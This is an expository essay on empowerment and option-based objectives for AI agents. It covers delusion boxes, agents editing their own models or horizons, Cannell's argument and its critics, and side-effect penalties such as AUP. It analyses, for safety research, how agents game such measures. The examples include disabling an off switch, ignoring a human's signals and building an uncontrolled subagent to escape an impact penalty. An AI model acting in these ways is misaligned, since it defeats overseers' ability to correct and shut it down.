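I(A; X, D) = I(A; X) + I(A; D | X) ≤ I(A; X) + 8

The robot can't reach any new places in any of the three set-ups. It has only arranged for its sensor to detect something it controls.

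One possible repair is to measure the agent's influence on the world instead of on its sensor. The data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, seems to support this. If the agent's actions A affect its sensor S only through the state of the world W, then

I(A; S) ≤ I(A; W)

A sensor can lose but not add information about what the agent did. Under this repair, the agent in the sensor experiment scores 5.36 bits everywhere, whatever detectors it has, so it can't raise its score by evolving new ones. Image-processing software can't raise I(A; S) either, unless it gets information about the agent's actions some other way.

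The inequality also gives a test for a delusion box. Suppose W is the world behind the box, and the robot is locked in, with 8 bits of empowerment at its sensor and 0 bits at W. If everything the robot saw came from W, its empowerment at the sensor could not exceed its empowerment at W, so it must have another way to affect its sensor. A designer who can measure W independently can look for this gap.

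But the display is part of the world, so if W includes it, the robot's first set-up still scores 10 bits under the repair. Measuring at the world can even make the problem worse, because it also counts effects the robot can't see. A second 8-bit display behind the robot would raise the score to 18 bits. In the 2005 paper, a neurosurgeon can see that a patient is able to make a particular neuron fire, although the patient will never notice. Measuring empowerment at the world instead of at the sensor would count that influence.

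To exclude the displays, a designer has to choose which part of the world counts, such as the robot's location. This works if the robot can't tamper with whatever measures its location. If the robot works out its location from its own camera, it could use a display to show itself a picture of another room.

### Options that exist only in the model

A robot that knows there is a display in front of its camera needn't believe the picture. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* suggests calculating an agent's utility from its model of the environment rather than its raw observations. In the robot's model, changing the picture would leave the robot in the same room, so it would gain nothing from the change. This is a good answer to the delusion box, but the agent needs an accurate model. According to the page, a wrong model can cause simpler disasters, as when a person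 mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry her hair with it.

An agent with a wrong model can overestimate its empowerment by counting options that don't exist. Suppose a robot can stay in a room with four real doors, where it has 2 bits of empowerment, or move to a room with eight doors, seven of which are painted on the wall. Using a model in which all eight doors are real, it calculates 3 bits for the second room. But there it can only go through the one real door or stay where it is, so its real empowerment is 1 bit. Moving to the second room raises its estimate by 1 bit and lowers its real empowerment by 1 bit.

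This kind of error can last a long time. A robot trying to reach the garden would walk into a painted door and learn that it isn't real. A robot that maximises empowerment counts doors as options without opening them, so it may stay in the second room indefinitely and never discover the mistake. Regularly testing a few of the options it counts would help, although some, like the one-way drops in the block world, can't be tested without losing others.

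An agent that can edit its model could raise its empowerment estimate directly. For the switch that goes to the wrong side 10% of the time, deleting the failures from the model raises the computed empowerment from 0.53 bits to 1 bit, while the real switch stays just as unreliable. The same could happen without deliberate editing if a training process adjusts the model to raise the empowerment estimate as well as to predict correctly. Training the model only on prediction would remove this incentive, but the agent would still tend to favour states whose empowerment the model overestimates.

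Much of the classic evidence can't show how serious this problem is. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* describes the usual set-up as one where the agent fully knows how its environment works. For most of their experiments, Klyubin and colleagues needed a model that let them put the agent back in the same situation and try something else, which is easy in a simulation and hard with a real robot.

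### Choosing the horizon

Even with a perfect model, someone has to choose the horizon, which is how far ahead empowerment is calculated. Klyubin and colleagues call it the main free variable in empowerment. In their example, chasing prey lowers a predator's empowerment over a short horizon because it uses time and energy, but a successful hunt raises it over a longer horizon because the predator lives to do more.

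Changing the horizon can also reverse which of two places has higher empowerment. Suppose one place has a panel with eight settings and nowhere to walk, and the other is an open field. The panel gives 3 bits at every horizon. In the field, the agent can reach 5 cells after one step (2.32 bits) and 13 after two (3.70 bits). An agent that maximizes empowerment therefore goes to the panel if it looks one step ahead and to the field if it looks two steps ahead.

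An agent that can set its own horizon can raise its score without moving. On the open grid, looking ten steps ahead instead of five raises empowerment from 5.93 to 7.79 bits. Scores are therefore comparable only if someone other than the agent fixes the horizon, and a designer could still pick the one that makes a favoured system look best.

A state can score highly even if the agent can't reach it. In a pole-balancing simulation with a ten-step horizon, Klyubin and colleagues found states that scored 0.07 bits higher than a still, upright pole. In these states, the pole was leaning to one side and swinging back towards the top. The researchers could start the simulation there, but the agent could not reach these states by its own actions. A controller that maximised empowerment one step at a time simply balanced the pole.

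### Gaining influence by ignoring what happens

An agent can also raise its measured influence by changing how it responds to what it sees. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define plasticity as the influence of an agent's observations on its later actions. They measure both directions of influence with directed information, which adds up what one stream newly reveals about the other at each step. If the agent acts first in every step, its influence on its observations is

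Σ I(A₁, …, Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁)

and the influence of its observations on its actions is

Σ I(O₁, …, Oᵢ₋₁ ; Aᵢ | A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁)

Empowerment is the maximum of the first sum over a set of possible agents, and plasticity is the maximum of the second over a set of possible environments. If the agent and environment are both fixed, there is nothing to maximise, and the first sum is a version of effective empowerment.

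The formulas treat the agent and its environment symmetrically, so the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment over the agent. In a poker game between Alice and Bob, Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment, and vice versa.

Abel and colleagues then prove that, for a given agent and environment over the same stretch of time, the sum of empowerment and plasticity can't exceed a fixed limit. The limit is roughly the number of steps times the number of bits in each action or each observation, whichever is smaller. An agent whose empowerment reaches this limit has no plasticity.

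Suppose a robot chooses between two doors at every step, and a visitor picks one at random and uses a light to show the robot which one to take next. The robot can see the light and which door it went through. If it always obeys, its plasticity is 1 bit per step and its effective empowerment is zero, because anyone who saw the last light knows which door it will take. If it ignores her and picks at random, the values are reversed. If it obeys 90% of the time, it has 0.53 bits of plasticity and 0.47 bits of effective empowerment.

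The robot can go through the same doors in every case. Training that rewards effective empowerment would still teach it to ignore the light, and the visitor would lose exactly as much influence over the robot as the robot's score gained. This is gaming if the score is meant to measure what the robot can do. Ordinary empowerment avoids the problem here because the obedient robot could choose either door, so it has 1 bit whether or not it uses that choice.

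The theorem sets an upper limit on the sum of an agent's empowerment and plasticity, so an agent well below the limit can increase both. Giving the robot two more doors and a second light raises the limit. Abel and colleagues also note that an agent can alternate between periods of high plasticity and periods of high empowerment, because the limit applies only within a single period.

Their illustration is a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and a hidden coin decides whether the light is on. In the room at the other end, the lever always works. The mouse can learn most about the coin where it has no control over the light, and nothing where it has full control. They suggest designing agents to balance learning and control, but they ran no experiments and leave practical ways of estimating either quantity to later work.

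Plasticity in this form is also an unreliable warning sign. In a deterministic environment it is always zero, because the agent's past actions fully determine what it observes. An agent that steers through a fixed maze by looking at the walls has no more plasticity than one that walks the same route blindfolded. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring how observations affect the agent's memory or beliefs instead, since an agent that has forgotten part of its past can still learn from a predictable world.

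## The argument that empowerment resists gaming because every goal needs power

An agent with a delusion box or a wall of light switches can raise its empowerment without being better prepared for the future. Jacob Cannell (2022) nevertheless proposes in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that advanced AI should maximise humanity's empowerment. Cannell thinks such an AI wouldn't need a detailed model of human values, because people with almost any values would like more health, wealth, knowledge and influence.

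According to Goodhart's law, a proxy tends to become a worse measure of its target once somebody optimises it. A school that tries to raise its exam results, for example, may end up teaching only exam technique. Anyone who gives a powerful optimiser a simple objective has to deal with this problem. Cannell has called empowerment about as immune to it as an objective can get.

### The argument in steps

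Cannell makes the case over a long post and many replies to comments. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. Almost any long-term goal is easier to reach from a position with more options. This is instrumental convergence: agents with different final goals share intermediate ones, such as staying alive and gaining resources.
2. The further ahead agents plan, the more alike their best plans become, whatever they finally want.
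3. Empowerment measures what those plans have in common.
4. Nobody knows exactly what people will want in the distant future, so the best stand-in for their goals is whatever lies closest to all of them, which is empowerment.
5. Optimising this stand-in harder therefore brings people closer to what they want, and Goodhart's law does no damage.

In symbols, let V(wₜ) be the value a person places on the state of the world at time t, P(wₜ) her power in that state, and f the procedure that turns an objective into a plan. Cannell claims that

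f(Σ βᵗ P(wₜ)) ≈ f(Σ βᵗ V(wₜ)) as β → 1

When β is close to 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. An AI that maximised the person's power would then choose about the same plan as one that knew her values.

Cannell concedes that nobody can compute empowerment exactly over long horizons, and that an optimiser may be able to game a practical approximation. He isn't very worried, because he thinks designers are unlikely to use bad approximations. He also thinks a bad one would hamper a selfish AI as much as a helpful one, since the two differ mainly in whose empowerment they maximise.

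This comparison omits a difference in how errors are discovered. An AI that seeks power as a means to some other goal will discover its mistakes about that power when it tries to use it. For example, a robot heading for the garden will find out that a door is only painted on the wall when it can't get through. An AI whose final objective is an estimate of somebody else's empowerment may not discover its mistakes, and the other person suffers the consequences.

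### What POWER measures

Cannell relies on existing theorems for the convergence of plans. Among the best known are those in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, where Alexander Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They represent a goal as a reward function R, which gives every state of a finite world a reward. V*(s, γ) is the most reward an agent could collect starting from state s, with each later step counting for less by a factor γ. Their measure, POWER, averages this over many possible reward functions:

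POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't change. The factor in front turns the total into a weighted average per step.

A simplified version of their main example has a starting point with three exits:

- Start → Off. The agent stays there for good.
- Start → L1 ⇄ L2. The agent can stay at L1, but it has to go back as soon as it reaches L2.
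- Start → R1 ⇄ R2. The agent can stay at either.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the agent cares about its long-run average reward. An agent that is off gets 1/2 on average. An agent at R1 can settle in the better of two states, and the better of two random draws averages 2/3. An agent at L1 can spend at most half its time at L2, so it averages 7/12.

| State | POWER, γ close to 1 | Empowerment |
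|---|---|---|
| Off | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| L1 | 0.58 | 1 bit |
| R1 | 0.67 | 1 bit |

L1 and R1 have the same empowerment at every horizon, because from either one the agent can choose which of two states to be in at the horizon. Whether the agent can stay in that state doesn't affect its empowerment, but matters a lot if the agent likes L2.

### What the theorems prove

POWER depends on which reward functions are averaged. If they reward only being off, Off has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore consider every way of shuffling a set of rewards among the states. They prove that if the paths open from one state include a copy of all the paths open from another, with the states relabelled, then the first state has more POWER than the second under at least as many shuffles as it has less.

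The paths from R1 include a copy of those from L1, plus the option of staying at R2. Swapping the rewards of the two rooms therefore turns every case that favours left into one that favours right, but some cases favour right both before and after the swap. If L1 is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, the agent should go left before the swap and right after it. But if R2 is worth 1, L1 is worth 0.6 and the rest are worth 0, the agent should go right and stay at R2. After the swap, L2 is worth 1 and R1 is worth 0.6. The agent could be at L2 only every other step, for an average of 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so it should still go right.

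Turner and colleagues prove similar results about behaviour. If two actions lead to separate regions and the first region contains a copy of the second, the first action is optimal under at least as many shuffles. They also show that agents maximising long-run average reward tend to avoid ending up in any one state they can never leave, such as shutdown. In the example, Off is the best exit for only about 24% of random reward functions. In the video game *Pac-Man*, most reward functions favour avoiding immediate death, though most look nothing like the game's score.

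This supports the first step of Cannell's argument well, at least in finite worlds where the agent sees everything and acts optimally. Turner and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove a superintelligent AI would seek power.

It supports the second step much less. Under most reward functions, the agent goes right, but some agents then settle at R1 and others at R2, so agents that make the same early moves can still use their position differently.

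Even at the first move, the choice that leads to more POWER can be suboptimal for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe a world, which also appears in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), where one first move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 but is optimal for only one third of random reward functions. Another leads to a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal for the other two thirds. The state with more POWER gives access to every worthwhile long-run outcome available from the other state, and to additional ones, but going there is a detour for most goals. It still has more POWER because POWER is an average, so a large gain for a few goals can outweigh a small loss for many. An assistant that maximised someone's POWER in this world would take her on a detour she probably didn't need.

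### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that people read far too much into results of this kind. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, is answering those who use them to argue that advanced AI may permanently disempower humanity. He separates three claims:

- Some things, such as money, would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
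- They are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose power.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. He accepts that the theorems bear on keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. But he finds no detailed argument from there to the third claim, only a conjecture by Turner and colleagues that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. He adds that an agent could seek POWER by shutting itself down, if it values shutdown most.

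He also objects to modelling agents that could outwit all of humanity as simple reward-maximisers that can't weigh the reasons against doing so.

The objection that matters most for Cannell is that counting reward functions doesn't show which goals an agent is likely to have. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the moral values of these four acts would favour one of the harmful ones, but this is no reason to expect a decent person to harm her. Designers choose reward functions for a purpose, and human goals aren't a random sample of all the ways to assign value to states.

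Cannell could reply that he doesn't need a random sample, since people plainly do better at most of their actual goals with more health and money. That seems right, but the evidence for it comes from what we know about people, and the theorems add little.

Thorstad also describes a way to game the count, the Dreamland Problem. He replaces Off with a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland has 100 states, each one step from all the others, POWER at that exit rises from 0.5 to 0.99, and empowerment rises from 0 to 6.6 bits. Going to Dreamland is then optimal for most reward functions.

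Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two bad choices. They could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much the same and value them similarly. In that case, we can't infer much about whether the agent will avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is only one state. Or they could say that the agent would go to Dreamland, in which case designers have an easy way to make the agent harmless.

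Dreamland raises the count by adding near-copies, as the blue train did. If the average includes only goals that value the near-copies equally, Dreamland's POWER goes back to 0.5. Its empowerment stays at 6.6 bits because the formula for channel capacity doesn't include goals.

### Averaging over goals or counting outcomes

Cannell's argument starts from how well people could do at various goals, which is exactly what POWER measures. Empowerment measures this less directly, and the bound that Ji and colleagues proved connects empowerment to later performance only under narrow conditions.

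Another difference is that POWER levels off as an agent gains options, while empowerment keeps growing. If an agent can settle in any of N places with random rewards between 0 and 1, its POWER is N / (N + 1). Going from ten places to a thousand raises POWER only from 0.91 to 0.999 but triples empowerment, from 3.3 to 10 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore has a strong reason to keep adding outcomes long after they have stopped helping with almost any goal.

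Empowerment may not converge as the horizon lengthens, which is a difficulty for an argument about long horizons. Turner and colleagues give an example in which empowerment depends on whether the number of steps in the horizon is odd or even, however long the horizon is. POWER, by contrast, always converges as γ approaches 1.

A commenter on *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* imagines an AI that forces a person to sit in front of a box that encrypts whatever she does and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The channel capacity is very high, but like the visitor who trusted the swapped door signs, she can't choose an outcome she wants. The commenter adds that the AI would score lower if it respected her wishes, since she might prefer to limit her own power, for instance so that she couldn't destroy the sun with a typo.

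POWER in its basic form has the same flaw, because it assumes the agent acts optimally, and an optimal agent would know the code. Turner and colleagues recognise the problem, pointing out that some policy has the reader pick a winning lottery ticket, although nobody would say the reader has the power to win. They therefore define a second version that uses the best policy the agent knows. Their example is a world with five possible endings, two of them hidden behind so many useless actions that the agent would almost never find them. With random rewards between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random scores 0.5, one that knows how to reach three endings scores 0.75, and one that knows how to reach all five scores 0.83. On this measure, someone who can't break the code on the box scores 0.5, however much of the universe the box controls.

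Cannell makes a similar point against simple channel capacity. Some fairly short sequence of keystrokes would give any of us control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, but we have no feasible way to work out what it is. He suggests counting only what an agent could realistically do. He also accepts that an echo command or a mirror would inflate the original measure. He would measure influence on the state of the world instead, although that still counts control over lamps and displays. He expects powerful AI to need solutions to these problems anyway.

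His argument is a good reason to care about how well people could pursue the goals they might have, given what they know, but a much weaker reason to maximise the number of distinguishable outcomes their actions could produce.

### Fun, company and rest

Steven Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, agrees that a clear-thinking person seeking empowerment would do many of the things people do anyway, like staying healthy, making friends and saving money. But he doesn't think people do these things for the sake of empowerment. Others may learn not to mess with a quick-tempered person, but he gets angry because that is his personality. Byrnes thinks evolution gave people many separate drives, such as a fear of heights, that together approximate a drive for empowerment. By Goodhart's law, the approximation can fail in new environments.

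Cannell replied that a general drive for control and information explains more than Byrnes thinks. A baby has to learn to control its own limbs, and soon learns that its parents' beliefs also affect what it can do. Cannell thinks the desire for social status grows out of this without a separate drive, though he accepts that sex is an exception.

They could leave this question open and still disagree about what AI should do. Byrnes insists that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves. Even if people evolved to enjoy company because allies were useful, they still enjoy it when it is no use to them. An AI that treated company only as a source of options would have no reason to protect that enjoyment.

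Cannell answers that much of what looks like using up power converts it into another form. An evening out with friends turns money into social influence, and a tourist on a deep-sea submarine trip gains knowledge and a story to tell. He also thinks fun is largely a product of the drive for empowerment, and that video games are popular because they exploit that drive. But he grants that some pleasures cause a net loss of power, such as an expensive meal eaten at home alone.

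This explains why an empowerment maximiser might approve of many dinners, but only those that increased someone's future influence. A visit to a dying friend adds very little to anyone's influence. An afternoon of rest also adds little, beyond what a person needs to be effective the next day.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter, worries that the AI would also change what people want. He compares changing values to water running downhill, where many rivers lead to the same ocean and the water that reaches it keeps no trace of its source. An AI that wants someone to be powerful doesn't care what she would use the power for, and would prefer that she not use it up. It would therefore like to turn her into someone who wants power for its own sake, whether she began as a human or a paperclip maximiser.

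The AI can gain from this even though channel capacity at a given moment doesn't depend on what she wants. Her wants affect which states she moves to next, and a person who never spends anything will reach states with more options.

Cannell first replies that an AI has to preserve a person's identity, or it is no longer empowering her. Steiner answers that a maximiser would work around this constraint, changing whatever it could while the result still counted as the same person. Cannell's second reply is that an AI seeking her empowerment would also give her power over itself, so it wouldn't need to override her goals. This reply is better, but it depends on the measure properly weighting her power over the AI. If the AI could raise her score further by withholding some of that power, it would have a reason to do so.

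Some goals don't benefit from more options, either. The commenter JenniferRM asks what would happen if someone decided, after 500 years of a full life, that she wanted to die. Cannell agrees that an AI devoted only to her empowerment would never want her to give up, and that the convergence fails for such goals. He argues that any well-aligned AI would prevent suicide anyway, mainly because most people who want to die would rather have their suffering removed. That may be true of most people, but another commenter notes that several countries allow euthanasia and thinks it is sometimes the right choice.

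### When the options have to be spent

Most goals involve using options at some point, and the convergence of plans helps least then. Suppose a woman has one coin, and any coin she saves becomes two the following year. She has ten years, and each coin gives her the same enjoyment whenever she spends it. Her best plan is to save everything until the tenth year and then spend all 512 coins.

An assistant that maximises her options would also save in each of the first nine years, but all her enjoyment comes from spending in the tenth. If the assistant always looks a year ahead, it will save in the tenth year too, and she will never enjoy any of the money. If its horizon stops at the end of the tenth year, it will have no steps left to count at the last moment, so every state will have zero bits and it will have no reason to prefer spending to saving.

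Removing the deadline doesn't help. If she lives forever and is patient enough, it is always better to wait one more year. A planner who always waits never spends anything, and neither does the assistant, so the two plans now agree completely but she gets nothing. Cannell expects people to become more patient as they live longer and predict the future better, and he thinks this strengthens his case.

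He accepts that empowerment always favours saving over spending, which is why his title says "almost". He suggests an AI could learn people's short-term values directly and use empowerment for the long term, or discount the future at the same rate as the people it serves. But he warns that too much discounting breaks the convergence his argument relies on.

Someone still has to decide where the short term ends. One commenter points out that an early cut-off makes the AI short-sighted, while a late one stops people from ever spending their money. A fixed cut-off also causes odd behaviour around that date, and a flexible one would be hard to design. The commenter cites a simulated moon landing in which a copilot that gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment kept the craft hovering. Cannell replies that the game is too short, and that a long-term maximiser would land, given limited fuel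 and years of life after touchdown.

That works for landing, because landing safely leads to more options later, but not for the meal, which leads to nothing further. Byrnes raised another timing problem in the comments on Cannell's post. An AI could spend Monday gathering resources and hand them to a person on Tuesday, or it could spend Monday brainwashing her to want power more, so that she gathers more resources herself from Tuesday onwards. He couldn't see how the formula would favour the first. Cannell answered that an AI more capable than people would do better to create the wealth itself. Brainwashing would then be less useful for earning money, but it would still stop her from spending it.

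In Cannell's mixed design, the learned values would have to prevent this and also decide when to spend the 512 coins and on what. He thinks short-term values are much easier to learn than long-term ones. But the learned values are also a proxy, and he doesn't claim they have any special protection from Goodhart's law.

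## Penalties that keep an agent's options from growing

A designer can also charge an agent for changing its options instead of rewarding it for having more. The usual purpose is to prevent side effects. Someone who tells a robot to carry a box across a room doesn't want it to break a vase on the way, but she can't list everything it should leave alone. She can instead give it

total reward = task reward − β × (distance from a baseline)

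The penalty measures how far the world is from a baseline situation, and β sets the penalty's weight. An agent games the penalty when it keeps the measured distance small while its real influence changes.

Empowerment is one candidate for measuring the distance, but Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues point out that it measures only totals (*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, 2018). If a robot swaps a plate of sushi on a conveyor belt for a vase, it loses some outcomes and gains others, and its empowerment could stay the same. They therefore compare the reachable states one at a time.

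### Counting the states an agent can still reach

The reachability R(x; y) of state y from state x is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. Otherwise it falls with the length of the trip. With a discount of 0.99 per step, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90. Relative reachability is the average loss across all states:

d(s; s′) = (1 / |S|) × Σ max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

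Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline, |S| is the number of states, and the sum covers every state y. A gain for one state can't cancel a loss for another.

Older methods checked only whether the agent could get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues show the problem with this in a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares, where a box blocks the way to a goal. Pushing the box down is quicker but traps it permanently in a corner. Pushing it right leaves it movable, but the agent ends up on the far side and can't restore the exact starting position. The older measure gives both moves the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the quicker one. Relative reachability gives the downward push a larger penalty because it makes every state with the box anywhere else unreachable.

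The penalty still rises less and less as the damage grows. In a room of 100 vases, each either intact or broken, breaking one puts half of all the states out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5 if travel time is ignored. The penalty is 0.75 for two broken vases and 0.999 for ten, so an agent that has broken ten has almost no reason to spare the other ninety. A penalty on lost empowerment would increase by 1 bit for each broken vase, but it would miss the swapped sushi.

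### Charging for changes in attainable reward

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a list of auxiliary goals, which the agent doesn't pursue. Their method is called attainable utility preservation, or AUP. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most discounted reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then did its best for that goal. With ∅ for doing nothing,

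penalty(s, a) = λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The weight λ has the same function as β. Dividing by the denominator makes the penalty a proportion of what the agent could already achieve.

The goals AUP uses can be random. Turner and colleagues argue that a robot that breaks factory equipment makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the one its designers should have given it. If the equipment stays intact, the designers can correct the robot's reward later. POWER averages attainable reward over many goals, whereas AUP measures the change for each goal separately, so it still penalizes an action that helps half the goals and hurts the other half equally.

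Penalising gains in ability as well as losses can discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. An agent can't achieve anything after it is shut down, so escaping shutdown counts as a gain compared with doing nothing, and a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage it. But penalising gains can also discourage an agent from making changes people want, as Krakovna and colleagues note.

### An off switch with numbers

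In one of the 2019 gridworlds, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables an off switch. It has to disable the switch to reach its goal, which is worth 1. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which is worth 1 per step. With the paper's discount of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 1 / (1 − 0.996) = 250. The paper sets λ to 0.67.

The simplest version of AUP looks at a single step. Turner and colleagues put the value of disabling the switch now at 250, and the value of doing nothing at 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on its next move. The penalty is 0.67 × 1/249, or about 0.003. Reaching the goal also ends the episode, which wipes out everything the agent could have achieved for the auxiliary goal and so costs the full 0.67. The total is

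1 − 0.67 − 0.003 ≈ 0.33

This beats doing nothing, which earns 0, so the agent disables the switch.

The full version looks further ahead by imagining that the agent does nothing for several steps after its move. If it has disabled the switch, it is still on, with about 250 within reach. If it hasn't, it is off and has 0. Disabling the switch now costs about 0.67 as well, and the total becomes

1 − 0.67 − 0.67 = −0.34

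The agent accepts shutdown. Ignoring small penalties for moving around, it would disable the switch again if λ were 0.4 or if the goal were worth 2. A large enough reward will outweigh the penalty for resisting shutdown.

### Choosing the baseline

A designer has three common choices of baseline, and each one allows a different failure.

If the penalty compares the world with its starting state, the agent is penalized even for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in an environment where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Once he eats it, the starting state can't be restored. Agents with a relative reachability or attainable utility penalty took the sushi off the belt and scored 0, where 1 is the best possible score. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

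**Inaction from the start.** The agent compares the world with what would have happened if it had never acted. This gives it no reason to touch the sushi, but it may undo its own useful work. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the penalty grows for as long as the vase stays intact. After collecting its reward, the agent puts the vase back on the belt. The vase then breaks, which returns the measured distance to zero.

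**Inaction from the last step.** This baseline compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting the vase back. But this stepwise baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase isn't broken yet, and by the time it falls, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the agent isn't penalized. Both research groups therefore added inaction rollouts, which simulate the agent doing nothing for a while after each alternative, as in the off-switch example.

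Turner and colleagues tested these choices in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction from the start | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
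| AUP, starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction from the start | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, single-step comparison | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Relative reachability was at a disadvantage here because it used the older baseline and did not penalize gains. Turner and colleagues expect it would pass all five tests with their baseline and a penalty on gains. In the crate world, AUP needed only about five random auxiliary goals.

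The gridworld experiments demonstrate particular failures well, but they are weak evidence that a penalty will work elsewhere. Researchers built the gridworlds around problems they already knew about. Krakovna and colleagues also tried eight values of β for each penalty and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer wanted. A designer who had that measure could use it as the reward.

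The stepwise baseline also has problems when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road with coffee in the car. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee would spill, so the agent gets no extra penalty for spilling it. They suggest comparing the agent's actions with following the road instead, but a safe default like this is hard to define for every task.

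Rollouts can also discourage an agent from cleaning up after itself. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) discusses this problem (Vika is Krakovna's forum name). Suppose an agent turns on a tap to fill a bucket. A running tap would eventually flood the room, so the penalty for turning it on includes the flood. Once the bucket is full, doing nothing would lead to a flood, so the agent receives another penalty if it prevents the flood by turning the tap off. It can avoid this second penalty by letting the room flood.

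### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Computing relative reachability exactly means comparing every state with every other, which is feasible only in tiny worlds. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced a much larger test in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which described both penalties as needing more research before they could be used in large, changing worlds. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell in a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns, and disturbing a single cell can set off a long chain of changes.

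Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, ran AUP on four SafeLife tasks. They measured side effects by how far the green cells, which didn't affect the reward, ended up from where they would have been without the agent. They compared AUP with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained with no penalty. They also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state.

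| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | Simple penalty compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | higher | 28% | less reward, similarly low side effects |
| Building, more green cells | lower | 63% | less reward, fewer side effects |
| Removing | about the same | about 75% | less reward, far fewer side effects |
| Building, with cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% | usually no reward |

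The simple penalty protected the green cells well where little changed on its own, but it failed when new cells kept appearing. AUP did best in that setting, which is encouraging because real environments also change on their own.

It is less clear why AUP worked. The designers used only one auxiliary goal, which was to maximize a single number. A neural network had learned to compress what the agent saw into that number. Turner and colleagues suspect that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together, so protecting one protects the others. But four or eight goals gave surprisingly poor results, although more goals had helped in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues also suggest that the penalty may have guided the agent towards its task, since AUP sometimes learned faster than PPO. Some of the benefit may therefore be unrelated to preserving options.

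The main tests used the worlds the agents had trained in. In a separate test on the easiest building task, AUP also caused fewer side effects than PPO when every episode took place in a new world. A large enough λ made the agent stop moving. The researchers measured only damage to the green cells, so none of the four tasks shows whether the penalty would stop an agent from gaining influence.

### A second robot that doesn't count

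AUP measures what one agent could achieve. In February 2020, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that the agent could escape the penalty by building another agent, which he called a subagent.

In his example, a robot gets a reward the first time any robot reaches a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to get a robot onto a red button, which is eight steps away. With a discount of 0.95 per step, the value of that goal at the start is 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. If the penalty applies only to gains in ability, measured against a baseline of inaction from the start, the robot has to stay at least eight steps from the red button. The short corridor to the blue button passes too close, so the robot takes a winding route of 28 steps and gets a discounted reward of 0.95²⁸, or about 0.24.

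The robot also has parts for a second robot. It can program this subagent to walk down the short corridor, ignore all further orders and never press the red button. The subagent needs nine steps, so if building it takes another five, the reward is 0.95¹⁴, or 0.49. Using the subagent earns more than the winding route as long as building it takes fewer than 19 steps.

When the subagent stands beside the red button, it is one step from pressing it, which would make the auxiliary goal worth 0.95. But the penalty depends on what the first robot could achieve. That robot is still eight steps away and can't give orders, so the goal's value for that robot stays at 0.66. The measured change is therefore zero, even though a robot has gained a position that the penalty was supposed to prevent.

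The trick works only if the first robot gives up control of the subagent. If the subagent obeyed shouted orders, the first robot could have the red button pressed in one step, and the penalty would rise. The subagent also must not press the red button on its own, since the first robot could then achieve the auxiliary goal just by waiting. Armstrong says this replaces a limit on what the agent can do with a weaker limit on what actually happens.

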